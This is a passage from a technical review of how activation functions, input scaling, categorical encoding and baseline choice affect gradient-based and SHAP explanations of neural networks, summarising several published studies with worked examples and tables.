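Each path from a network's input to its output adds a term to the gradient, which is the product of the weights and the activation functions' slopes along that path. The weights are fixed after training, so the gradient can differ between two inputs only if the slopes differ. An activation function's curvature (its second derivative) measures how fast its slope changes, which is why curvature appears in the previous section's limit on the gradient.

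The table compares four activation functions. GELU is common in transformers, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Activation function | Formula | Range of slopes | Largest curvature | Slope at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 or 1 | none, but the slope jumps at 0 | 1 |
| Softplus, sharpness b | ln(1 + e^(bz))/b | 0 to 1 | b/4 | 0.95 (b = 1) |
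| tanh | tanh z | 0 to 1 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | −0.13 to 1.13 | 0.80 | 1.01 |

If the value entering a ReLU unit rises above zero, the slope goes from 0 to 1, however small the step. A step of 0.1 changes the slope of softplus by at most 0.025 when b = 1, and by at most 0.25 when b = 10. The size of the step at a unit also depends on the weights, since an incoming weight of 10 turns an input step of 0.1 into a step of 1.

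The range of slopes an activation function can have also affects explanations. A tanh unit with a large input is almost flat, so a gradient explanation gives it almost no weight even if it contributes a lot to the output. GELU slopes downwards for inputs below about −0.75, so raising an input in that range lowers the unit's output slightly.

### Linear regions

Once we know which units of a ReLU network are on, the network is a linear function of its inputs. Take

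f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₂ − 1).

At (3, 0.99) only the first unit is on, so f = x₁ − x₂ and the gradient is (1, −1). At (3, 1.01) both units are on, so f = x₁ + x₂ − 2 and the gradient is (1, 1). The output is 2.01 at both points, but the score of x₂ changes from −1 to 1.

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, built an explanation method called OpenBox on this property. They proved that the inputs sharing one on-off pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. Let D⁽ˡ⁾ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer l that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Within a region, the class scores of a network with L layers of weights are

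W⁽ᴸ⁾ D⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ … D⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾ x + constant.

The product of the matrices has one row per class, and OpenBox uses the row for a class as the explanation of that class's score. The row is also the gradient of the score, so for a ReLU network the plain gradient describes the function exactly within a region. OpenBox adds the inequalities that define the region. At (3, 0.99) these are x₁ > x₂ and x₂ < 1, and the reader can see from the second that the explanation will stop applying if x₂ increases slightly.

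A network with N ReLU units has up to 2ᴺ activation patterns, but the data usually produce far fewer. Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden units on 20,000 points in a plane, and the points produced 266 of about 4.2 million possible patterns. They also trained two networks with ten hidden units each, which have 1,024 possible patterns. The data produced 78 patterns in the network that separated ankle boots from bags and 23 in the one that separated coats from pullovers. About half of the test images had the same explanation as their nearest neighbour. LIME's explanations of neighbouring images were much less alike.

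They also retrained the two clothing networks with constraints that kept the weights non-negative and sparse. The number of regions fell from 78 to 3 in one network and from 23 to 18 in the other, and the explanations became easier to read. Test accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

A network with ten hidden units has few borders between linear regions, so results from such small networks probably overstate how often neighbouring inputs share a region in a large network. Consistency is guaranteed only within a region, as the example with two units shows. Softplus, tanh and GELU networks have no linear regions, so their gradient is exact only at a single point, but it changes gradually from there.

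### A different explanation for the same output

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that an explanation can change greatly while the network's output barely changes. They used a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet and tested six explanation methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, on 100 randomly selected images each. They altered each image almost imperceptibly so that its explanation resembled that of an unrelated photograph. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. Results were similar for three other architectures.

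They explain this geometrically. Inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, the gradient can change direction over a short distance. In the example above, the inputs with an output of 2.01 lie on the line x₁ − x₂ = 2.01 when x₂ is below 1 and on x₁ + x₂ = 4.01 when it is above 1. The two lines meet at a right angle, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees at the corner.

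For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

change in the gradient's direction ≤ b · C · d,

where d is the distance between the two inputs measured along the surface, and C depends on the weights. The result also requires that the gradient doesn't become too short. Halving b halves the limit. On a curved surface, d can be much longer than the straight line between two images, so images that look alike can be far apart in the sense that matters here.

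Integrated gradients are less sensitive to such corners, but they can still change abruptly. With a baseline of (0, 0), they give (3, −0.99) at both points in the example, because almost all of the line from the baseline stays on the same side of the border. For the single unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂), however, the scores change from (3, −2.99) at (3, 2.99) to (0, 0) at (3, 3.01), even though the output falls only from 0.01 to 0. This happens because the whole line from the baseline switches sides.

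Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derived a limit for integrated gradients in a model with one unit and weights w. Per unit of input change, the scores change by at most

σ‖w‖ + ½ κ‖w‖² · (distance from the baseline),

where σ is the activation function's steepest slope and κ is its largest curvature. Like the limit on the gradient, this one is infinite for ReLU.

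### Smoothing the explanation or the model

One way to use softplus is to replace ReLU only when computing the explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues did this and kept the trained ReLU network for predictions. As they lowered the sharpness of softplus, b, the explanations of the altered images moved back towards those of the original images for every method they tested. A sharpness of about 1 worked well. Their approach needs one forward and backward pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad, which had a similar effect, typically needs 10 to 50.

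For a single ReLU unit, replacing ReLU with softplus smooths the gradient in the same way as SmoothGrad. The slope of softplus is the probability that the unit would be on if we added bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8/b to its input, and SmoothGrad estimates that probability by sampling. In deeper networks the two methods are only approximately equivalent, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that their maps looked similar.

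Replacing the activation function after training changes the function being explained. With softplus at b = 1, the example network's score for x₂ is 0.11 at (3, 0.99) and 0.13 at (3, 1.01), so the jump from −1 to 1 almost disappears. But the output at (3, 0.99) also changes from 2.01 to 3.51, so the stable explanation describes a different network from the one used for predictions. The size of the difference also depends on the architecture. DenseNet-121 needed a larger b than the other networks before its softplus maps resembled its ReLU maps.

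The other option is to train with softplus from the start, so that the same smooth network is used for both prediction and explanation. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, using one convolutional architecture that reached up to 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They added random noise to the inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5% of the input range. Accuracy fell comparatively little, but the original network's explanations changed considerably. Explanations changed less in networks trained with softplus, a penalty on large weights or a penalty on curvature, and they changed least when all three were combined.

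The weight penalty can help even with ReLU. The gradient of a unit v · ReLU(wz) jumps from 0 to vw, so smaller weights make the jump smaller without removing it. However, random noise is a milder test than the specially chosen images of the 2019 paper, so good results on noise don't guarantee good results on those images.

Smaller weights may help partly because they shrink the gradients, and rescaling the saliency map would cancel that part of the benefit. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) avoids this problem by dividing the curvature by the size of the gradient. This normalised curvature has an upper limit that depends on the slopes and normalised curvatures of the individual layers. Networks trained to keep their normalised curvature low had more robust gradients and lost no accuracy on the training data.

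### From the activation function to the grain of a saliency map

The studies so far compare the explanations of neighbouring images. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, examined differences between neighbouring pixels in one map, which make gradient maps look grainy. They measured the grain by expected frequency,

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

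where S(ω) is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency ω. If nine tenths of the power has one cycle across the image and the rest has 20, EF is 2.9. If the power is split equally, EF is 10.5. They replaced the scores by their ranks first, so the overall size of the gradient doesn't affect the result.

Their theory links a smooth activation function to a smooth map in three steps:

- **From the activation function to the kernel.** Training a very wide network is approximately the same as fitting f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), a weighted sum over the training examples xᵢ. The neural tangent kernel k measures how strongly training on one input affects the output for another. For ReLU, k has a sharp point where the two inputs coincide and their correlation is 1. Smoothing ReLU with Gaussian noise of variance 1/b reduces the correlation that enters the kernel. If the values entering a unit have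 variance 1 and b = 1, a correlation of 1 becomes 0.5, so the kernel never reaches its sharp point.
- **From the kernel to the function.** A sum of smooth kernels is smooth, so the trained network has less high-frequency content.
- **From the function to the map.** Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. A smooth function therefore tends to give them similar gradients, while a sharp change in the function can give them very different ones.

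The printed proof of the first step adds b to the variance instead of 1/b, which would mean that a sharper softplus gives a smoother network. With this corrected, the argument supports the paper's claim. The third step relies on a simplified case with one training example and a linear approximation, and Mehrpanah and colleagues advise caution about conclusions from kernel theory.

For plain convolutional networks, the experiments match the theory. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks with different values of b on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two resolutions of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using ten random seeds for each. In all four settings, EF rose on average as b increased and softplus approached ReLU. They attribute the variation between individual runs to the initial weights.

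Training stopped when a network reached a set validation accuracy (80% for Fashion MNIST, 70% for CIFAR-10 and 60% for Imagenette), so that accuracy wouldn't explain the difference in the maps. Most studies of architecture lack this valuable control, although it meant that the networks were not fully trained. After about 200 epochs without the limit, ReLU networks still had grainier maps, but the trend was less clear and the accuracies no longer matched.

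Among other parts of the architecture, skip connections increased the high-frequency content slightly, batch normalisation generally increased it a lot, and depth had little effect. The results for skip connections and batch normalisation seem to conflict with the theory of shattered gradients, in which both keep gradients more similar. But that theory compares the gradients of different inputs in untrained networks, while EF compares neighbouring pixels in the map of one input after training, so a network could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave the discrepancy to future research.

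The theory's prediction did not hold for vision transformers. GELU is smooth, so a GELU transformer should have a lower EF than a ReLU one. But when Mehrpanah and colleagues trained both on Imagenette, the EF was 0.248 with GELU and 0.239 with ReLU (in units of 10⁻⁴). They suggest that this is because transformers have a different type of kernel. The gap could also be due to chance, since it is only about 4% and the paper gives no spread across seeds for this comparison. In either case, the activation function doesn't have the large effect in transformers that it has in small convolutional networks.

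### Is a smoother map more faithful?

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that methods such as SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM produce readable maps by explaining a smoother substitute for the network. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the network and the substitute, summed over the data. The substitute is usually implicit, so they estimate the gap as the difference in EF between the plain gradient map and the method's map.

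The table gives their results for a convolutional network on Imagenette, in units of 10⁻⁴. The softplus network has b = 0.9.

| Method | EF, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | EF, softplus | Gap, softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
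| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

Training with softplus reduced the EF of the gradient map by 48%, while applying SmoothGrad to the ReLU network reduced it by 27%. The softplus network's gradient map is also the exact gradient of the model that makes the predictions. In that sense, training with a smooth activation function can make a map more readable without making it less faithful.

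The estimated gap is a weak measure of faithfulness, though, because it compares the average frequency of two maps, not their content. If we turn a gradient map upside down, it highlights the wrong pixels, but its EF is unchanged and its gap is zero. A large gap means that the two maps differ, but not that the method is wrong. Integrated gradients measure contributions relative to a baseline, so they can differ from the gradient and still be correct.

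Whether the smoothed explanation of a ReLU network is faithful depends on the size of the input change the reader has in mind. At (3, 0.99), the example network has a gradient of −1 for x₂, which is correct for an increase of up to 0.01. But the output rises by 0.48 if x₂ increases by 0.5, and by 0.50 if x₂ decreases by 0.5. For changes of that size, a score near zero describes the average effect of x₂ better than −1 does, although it doesn't show that the output rises in both directions. A user who explains a smoothed copy should at least check that it makes the same predictions as the original.

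People can judge whether a saliency map looks convincing, but not whether it matches the network's calculations. Bhusal and colleagues trained networks to resist small, harmful changes to images (adversarial training) and added a layer that blurs the feature maps. In their study, 65 participants rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. The researchers therefore tested faithfulness separately by removing pixels, and they report that the blurring didn't reduce it.

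The same experiment shows why one measure of stability isn't enough. Adversarial training made saliency maps change less when the researchers added noise to the images. But relative to changes in the network's output, the maps became less stable on all three datasets, and blurring only partly reversed this. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 90.9% to about 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on Imagenette. With blurring, it was 80.8% and 66.6%.

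### Which explanation methods agree

The activation function also determines when different methods give the same scores. Let unit j receive the total zⱼ, including its bias, and output φ(zⱼ). Suppose its relevance under the basic LRP rule equals its output times the gradient, φ(zⱼ)gⱼ. The rule then gives a unit with output aᵢ in the layer below

Rᵢ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · [φ(zⱼ)/zⱼ] · gⱼ.

Gradient times input uses the same formula, with the slope φ′(zⱼ) in place of φ(zⱼ)/zⱼ. For ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the two methods give the same result at every layer down to the inputs.

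Because zⱼ includes the bias, the equivalence also holds for networks with biases, as long as each bias receives its share of the relevance. In the earlier counterexample, both versions of the function then give (3, −1), the same as gradient times input, and the bias receives the remaining −1.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) states the equivalence for all piecewise linear activation functions when the calculation includes the biases. This claim is slightly too general, because each linear piece must also lie on a line through the origin. For example, a function that equals z up to z = 1 and stays at 1 after that is piecewise linear, but at z = 2 its slope is 0 while φ(z)/z is 0.5.

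The next table gives the sum of the scores for x₁ and x₂ under three methods, for one unit without a bias. The unit receives z = x₁ − x₂, which equals 2 at the point (3, 1). Integrated gradients use a zero baseline, and softplus has b = 1.

| Activation function | Output | LRP, basic rule | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| tanh | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
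| GELU | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 2.17 |
| Softplus | 2.13 | 2.13 | 1.43 | 1.76 |

Integrated gradients, LRP and gradient times input give the same scores when the activation function is ReLU. With tanh and GELU, gradient times input differs from the other two. With softplus, all three differ because softplus outputs 0.69 at the baseline instead of 0. In a single unit, the scores always have the ratio 3 to −1, so the ranking of the inputs stays the same, but the ranking can change when units are combined. For tanh(2x₁) + tanh(x₂/2) at (1, 1), integrated gradients and LRP give about (0.96, 0.46), which ranks x₁ first, while gradient times input gives about (0.14, 0.39), which ranks x₂ first.

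Softplus causes a further problem for LRP because its output isn't zero when its input is zero. The ratio φ(z)/z is 7.4 at z = 0.1 and −6.4 at z = −0.1, so a tiny change in z can reverse the sign of a large score. Mehrpanah and colleagues list LRP as undefined for their softplus network. Dividing by z may be the reason, but they also list LRP as undefined for their ReLU transformer, so the cause could be something else.

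Researchers often adapt the LRP rule to the activation function. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) notes that LRP assumes the non-negative values that ReLU produces, whereas GELU also outputs negative ones. Its modified rule passes relevance only through positive contributions. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) finds that the theory behind many LRP rules also depends on the activation function, because certain higher-order terms vanish for ReLU networks but not for transformers or LSTMs. If a researcher uses different LRP rules for two networks with different activation functions, the maps may differ because of the rules and not because of what the networks learned.

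### Smooth activations and repeated training

Smooth activation functions may also make retrained networks more alike. Shamir, Lin and Coviello (2020), in *Smooth Activations and Reproducibility in Deep Networks*, argued that ReLU's sudden changes of slope can lock some units into a state early in training, and other units then adjust around them. Which units lock depends on the order of the examples, so two runs can reach equally good solutions that make different predictions. Their alternative, SmeLU, replaces the corner of ReLU with a piece of a parabola:

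SmeLU(z) = (z + h)²/(4h) for z between −h and h,

with 0 below this range and z above it. Its largest curvature is 1/(2h), which is 0.2 for h = 2.5 and therefore close to that of softplus at b = 1.

They trained 40 networks with each setting to predict clicks on advertisements in the public Criteo dataset. They then measured how far a network's predicted probability was from the average of all 40, as a percentage of that average. The difference was 36.3% for ReLU and 22.5% for SmeLU with h = 2.5, and SmeLU was also slightly more accurate. Smoothness alone didn't reduce the differences, however, since Swish, a smooth function close to GELU, had differences of 39.5 to 45.3% and lower accuracy on this dataset.

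Some of SmeLU's advantage may come from avoiding failed training runs. The area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, had a standard deviation of 0.0144 across the ReLU runs and 0.0012 across the SmeLU runs. A few poor ReLU networks could account for much of the difference in predictions, in which case we could learn little from it about how much equally accurate networks differ.

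Shamir and colleagues did not compute explanations, and more similar predictions don't necessarily lead to more similar explanations. The functions f(x) and f(x) + 0.01 sin(100x) never differ by more than 0.01, but their gradients can differ by 1. Low curvature limits this difference. If two functions of one variable differ by at most e everywhere and neither has a curvature above K, an inequality proved by Edmund Landau implies that their gradients differ by at most 2√(eK). For e = 0.01 and K = 0.25, this is 0.1, but there is no such limit for ReLU networks.

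Smooth activation functions could make explanations more reproducible, but only if retrained networks agree on all inputs near a test example, whichever way its pixels change, and not just on the example itself. One could test this directly by retraining ReLU networks and networks with smooth activations from many seeds, matching them for accuracy, and comparing their explanations.

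## Do the scaling and encoding of inputs change explanations?

Scaling and encoding can change an explanation even when every prediction stays the same. For example, the model f = 2x predicts 10 at x = 5, and gradient times input gives x a score of 2 × 5 = 10. If x has a mean of 4 in the data and we subtract it first, the input becomes v = 1 and the same model becomes f = 2v + 8. The prediction is still 10, but the score is now 2, because the constant 8 is not assigned to any input. The score changes because it measures the effect of x relative to zero before the subtraction and relative to the mean afterward.

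The table adds two other common kinds of scaling. Maximum-absolute scaling divides a variable by its largest absolute value, here 10. A z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, here 0.5.

| Scaling | Scaled input v | Model | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients, baseline at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2v | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Maximum-absolute | 0.5 | 20v | 20 | 10 | 2 |
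| Centring | 1 | 2v + 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| z-score | 2 | v + 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The gradient depends on the units of the inputs, and gradient times input depends on where their zero is. Moving zero can reverse the ranking of the inputs. For f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ at (5, 2), where the inputs have means of 4 and 1, gradient times input gives (10, 6) on the raw data and (2, 3) after centring, so x₂ replaces x₁ as the input with the higher score.

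Integrated gradients with a baseline at the mean don't depend on an input's units or zero point. This property is called affine scale invariance, and Shapley values have it too. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) illustrates it with a model that uses temperature, which should get the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits integrated gradients into two factors, the input's distance from the baseline and the average gradient between them. Doubling the scale of an input doubles the distance and halves the gradient, so their product stays the same.

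The invariance holds only if the baseline goes through the same conversion as the input. A user who sets the baseline to 0 in both versions of the temperature model compares the input with 0 °C in the Celsius version and with about −18 °C in the Fahrenheit version.

*Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine* (Salih, 2024) argues that scaled inputs have no units, so a clinician can't learn how much one extra kilogram raises a patient's risk. For gradients with respect to standardized inputs, this is easy to fix by dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of weight is 15 kg, a gradient of 0.3 per standard deviation is 0.02 per kilogram.

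Taking logarithms or square roots has a different effect because these transformations are nonlinear. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, proved that Shapley values don't change if we re-express each variable separately with a smooth, reversible function. Integrated gradients can change. With a zero baseline, they split x₁x₂ evenly at (1, 1), but if the model receives s = √x₁ instead of x₁, the same function becomes s²x₂, and s gets 2/3 while x₂ gets 1/3. As Amoukou and colleagues note, training on transformed data also generally produces a different model, which can change the explanation further.

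### Shifted images

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested the effect of shifting the zero point of the inputs without retraining. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network to compensate for the shift. A unit in the first layer computes wᵀx + b, so if every image shifts by m, changing the bias to b − wᵀm keeps the unit's output the same. Both networks were 98.3% accurate and gave identical outputs for corresponding images.

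| Method | Saliency maps of the two networks |
|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Identical |
| Gradient times input, LRP | Different |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Different |
| Integrated gradients, black image as baseline | Identical |

When Kindermans and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to any of these methods, it behaved like the underlying method. They argue that a reliable method should be unaffected by a shift in the input that doesn't affect the model, a requirement they call input invariance.

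After the shift, black is −1 and white is 0, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline compares the input with a black image in the first network and a white image in the second. The first network alone would produce the same two maps if given a black and then a white baseline. Gradient times input has the same problem, but it has no baseline for the user to correct. In the second network, the white strokes of the digit have the value 0, so they score 0 and the attribution goes to the background.

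A black baseline doesn't work for every shift. Kindermans and colleagues also shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps from integrated gradients with either baseline. Their black baseline was a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data, which no longer corresponded to the original black image after this shift. The matching baseline is the original black image plus the checkerboard, which would give the same scores as before the shift. PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference point from the covariance of the data, passed all their tests without such a correction.

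They also showed that a shift can produce almost any map. To make gradient times input give the scores s for an image x, one can shift the data by

m = s/∇f(x) − x,

dividing pixel by pixel. They used a drawing of a cat for s and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The explanation of the digit then showed a cat. Anyone would notice a cat, but as they point out, similar tampering would be much harder to spot in audio or text.

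### Simulations with known effects

Kindermans and colleagues compared maps with each other. Koenen and Wright compared explanations with the true effects, which they knew because they had generated the data themselves with the formula

Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + β₁₂g(X₁₂) + noise.

The function g was linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, and all 12 inputs had equally strong effects. The continuous inputs were normally distributed with means between −2 and 2. In separate simulations, all 12 inputs were categorical, with 4 or 12 levels whose effects rose in equal steps from −1 to 1. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 200 simulated datasets for each setting.

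They tested continuous inputs without scaling, with z-scores and with maximum-absolute scaling. For categories, they tested four encodings:

- **Label encoding** numbers the levels.
- **One-hot encoding** gives each level its own column, which is 1 for cases at that level and 0 otherwise.
- **Dummy encoding** does the same but leaves out one level.
- **Binary encoding** writes the level's number in binary, with one column per digit.

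For each input, they calculated the Pearson correlation between its scores and its true effects β·g(x) across 1,000 test cases.

| Group of methods | Correlation with the true effects |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Poor and unstable throughout, and sometimes negative for categories |
| Gradient times input, most LRP rules | High for linear effects and most encodings, but lower and less stable for non-linear effects, especially without centring |
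| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Lower with a zero baseline if the data are unscaled, maximum-absolute scaled or label-encoded, but high with a baseline at the mean |
| DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP | High throughout |

The αβ-rule of LRP did much worse than the other LRP rules. The gradient's failure is unsurprising, because a linear effect has the same gradient in every case, so the gradient can't show how the effect varies between cases.

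Pearson correlation does not change when all scores shift by a constant, so the scores of 10 and 2 in the opening example would count as equally good. This explains why scaling made little difference for linear effects. The position of zero matters more when the true effect is curved, such as |x − 4| where x has a mean of 4.

| | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 5 | x = 6 | Correlation with the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
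| True effect | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Gradient times input, raw | −2 | −3 | 5 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Gradient times input, centred | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, raw, zero baseline | −2 | −3 | −3 | −2 | 1 |

Gradient times input assumes that the slope at x continues to zero. On the raw data, the line from x = 5 or 6 to zero crosses the bend at 4, so the assumption fails. After centring, the bend is at zero, so the line no longer crosses it. Koenen and Wright explain their results in the same way: a straight-line approximation from zero is less accurate when zero isn't a neutral value for the data.

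Their explanation doesn't fully cover integrated gradients, which follow the function's curve. For an exactly additive function, integrated gradients give each input β(g(x) − c), where c is a constant, so the correlation is perfect with any baseline. The lower correlations of integrated gradients with a zero baseline must therefore come from the trained networks, which only approximate the additive function. A baseline far from the data probably lowers the correlations further, because the path between it and the input can pass through regions where the network saw few examples. A baseline at the mean keeps the path closer to the data.

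Z-scoring shifts each input so that its mean is zero. Gradient times input then measures effects relative to a neutral value, the mean, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline use the mean as their baseline. The networks predicted about equally well with all three kinds of scaling (R² differed by at most 0.03), so better models are unlikely to explain the advantage of z-scores.

The advantage of one-hot encoding is harder to interpret. It may arise because each level has its own column, so the network can learn the level's effect as a single weight. But the networks with one-hot encoding also predicted better. With 12 levels, their R² was 0.48, compared with 0.42 for binary encoding and 0.37 for label and dummy encoding. Koenen and Wright compared the scores with the effects in the data, not in the network, so a faithful explanation of a poor network would also have a low correlation.

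The equal steps between the levels' effects may also have made the other encodings look better than they would on real categories, which rarely have such a convenient order. If the levels are numbered in order of their effects, label encoding makes the effect a linear function of the label. Four levels coded 00, 01, 10 and 11 can likewise have effects of −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 by adding one term per digit.

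Two further simulations used z-scores or addressed a different question. When some effects were weaker than others, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP tended to track the weak and moderate ones best. Koenen and Wright then generated 20 inputs, only half of which affected the output, and checked whether the ten highest-scoring inputs in each case were those ten. Gradients identified them almost perfectly for linear effects and categorical inputs. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did clearly worse, even with a baseline at the mean. One likely reason is that an important input scores close to zero whenever its value is close to the baseline, while its gradient stays large.

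The simulations used only dense networks and data without interactions or correlated inputs. Interactions can make methods disagree even when they share a baseline, so z-scores and one-hot encoding may not bring the methods into such close agreement on other data.

### When the mean is a poor baseline

The mean isn't always neutral either. The mean of a yes-or-no variable might be 0.4, a value nobody can have, and *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) warns against using zero or the mean automatically. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that simulate physical processes, treats zero as a natural baseline for heat but recommends a mean for permeability, because a permeability of zero blocks the flow of fluid. It reports that the choice of baseline hardly affected faithfulness, but it evaluated each baseline against a reference calculated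 with that same baseline, so the test couldn't show how much the two explanations differed.

The inputs in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) are sparse, with about 87% of their values equal to zero. With a zero baseline, those values would all receive zero attribution, like the black pixels in an image of a digit, so the explanation could never show that a feature's absence mattered. The paper therefore uses the mean as the baseline.

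For image networks, the best baseline may depend on the architecture. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve baselines and found no consistent pattern. Replacing a zero baseline with the mean of each colour channel lowered one measure of instability from 1.60 to 1.41 in one network but raised it from 1.07 to 2.74 in another.

Averaging over many baselines from the data avoids having to choose one, but the result then depends on which examples the method draws. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on a transformer that predicts credit problems, with a new random set of 100 background examples each time. For 67.7% of the 9,000 test cases, the most important input was not the same in all five runs. The top three inputs differed in 49% of comparisons between two runs, but in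 only 19% with 1,600 background examples.

### Adding up the scores of a category

One-hot encoding splits one variable into several columns, whose individual explanation scores can be arbitrary. For example, a smoker variable becomes the columns "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no", which always add up to 1. As with any two redundant inputs, equally accurate networks can divide the credit between them differently. The usual remedy, which Koenen and Wright also used, is to add up the columns' scores.

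The sum works if each column adds its own separate amount to the output, but it can mislead if columns interact. Consider a category with levels a, b and c, an input x between 0 and 1, and two networks:

A = ReLU(x + z_b − z_a − 1) and B = ReLU(x + z_b − 1).

For every possible person, both networks output x if the category is b and 0 otherwise. The table gives the Shapley values for a person with x = 1 and category b, compared with a baseline of x = 0 and category a. The Shapley value of column z_c is 0 in both networks.

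| Network | x | z_a | z_b | Sum for the category | Category treated as one variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The sums differ because the method switches the columns one at a time and so evaluates impossible people who belong to both a and b, for whom the networks give different outputs. Integrated gradients give the same column scores here because their path passes through mixtures of categories.

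Amoukou and colleagues say that adding up the Shapley values of a category's columns is generally unjustified. They recommend treating the columns as a single player, and they prove that this gives the Shapley value of the original variable. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) also calls the sum "a common misconception". It recommends the Owen value, which divides the credit first between variables and then between each variable's columns.

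An earlier paper by the same group, *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün, 2021), measured the difference on census data, using a random forest that predicted income from marital status, type of employer, race and education. Switching from the sum to the single player changed the ranking of these variables in 10% of 5,000 cases.

Another solution is to explain the preprocessing and the network together. Hwang, Lee and colleagues apply SHAP to f(x) = g(T(x)), where T is the encoding and g is the network. SHAP then replaces one whole category with another, so it never creates a person with two categories for the same feature. This works with methods that need only the model's outputs, but gradient-based methods can't use it for categories because f has no derivative with respect to a category.

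### Tests on real data

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested common preprocessing choices on US census data from Virginia. Their models were gradient-boosted trees, not neural networks. In one experiment they grouped age into ranges and retrained the model. With fewer ranges, SHAP gave age less importance on average. For people whose most important input had been age, age often fell three to five places in the importance ranking.

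For some people, the rank of age changed by as much as 20 places. The income data have only eight variables, so the ranking must have counted one-hot columns separately, which makes the change look larger than it would in a ranking of whole variables.

A faithful explanation should reflect much of this change. If a model's input records only whether someone is under or over 50, the model can't distinguish a 30-year-old from a 40-year-old, so age may actually affect its predictions less. The same applies when a developer merges two racial categories and retrains the model.

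In a second experiment, Hwang, Bell and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the data they gave to SHAP. They searched for age ranges that would make age look unimportant, as a company might before an audit. They required the explanation to match the original prediction at least as often as it did with ranges of equal width. On the income data, the scores added up to the originally predicted class for 88.6% of people when they split age into two ranges and 94.6% when they split it into seven.

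Checking that the predicted class stays the same is a weak test, because replacing a person's age with a typical value for its range can change the model's score without changing its decision. SHAP then correctly explains the score for the altered data, but the company presents this as an explanation of the score for the person's real data. An auditor can prevent this by obtaining the original data and explaining the complete decision pipeline.

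There is less evidence from neural networks on real data. *Explaining deep neural network models for electricity price forecasting with XAI* (2025) reports that standard attribution methods gave very similar results for networks with normalised inputs. This is consistent with the simulations, but the paper attributes the agreement to its smooth tabular data and doesn't compare the results with those for unscaled inputs.

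## What happens when the inputs are reduced in dimension first?

A developer can train a network on a few principal components instead of the original variables, which changes both the function the network learns and the variables used to explain it. If an analyst instead rewrites a network already trained on the original variables so that it accepts components, only the variables change.

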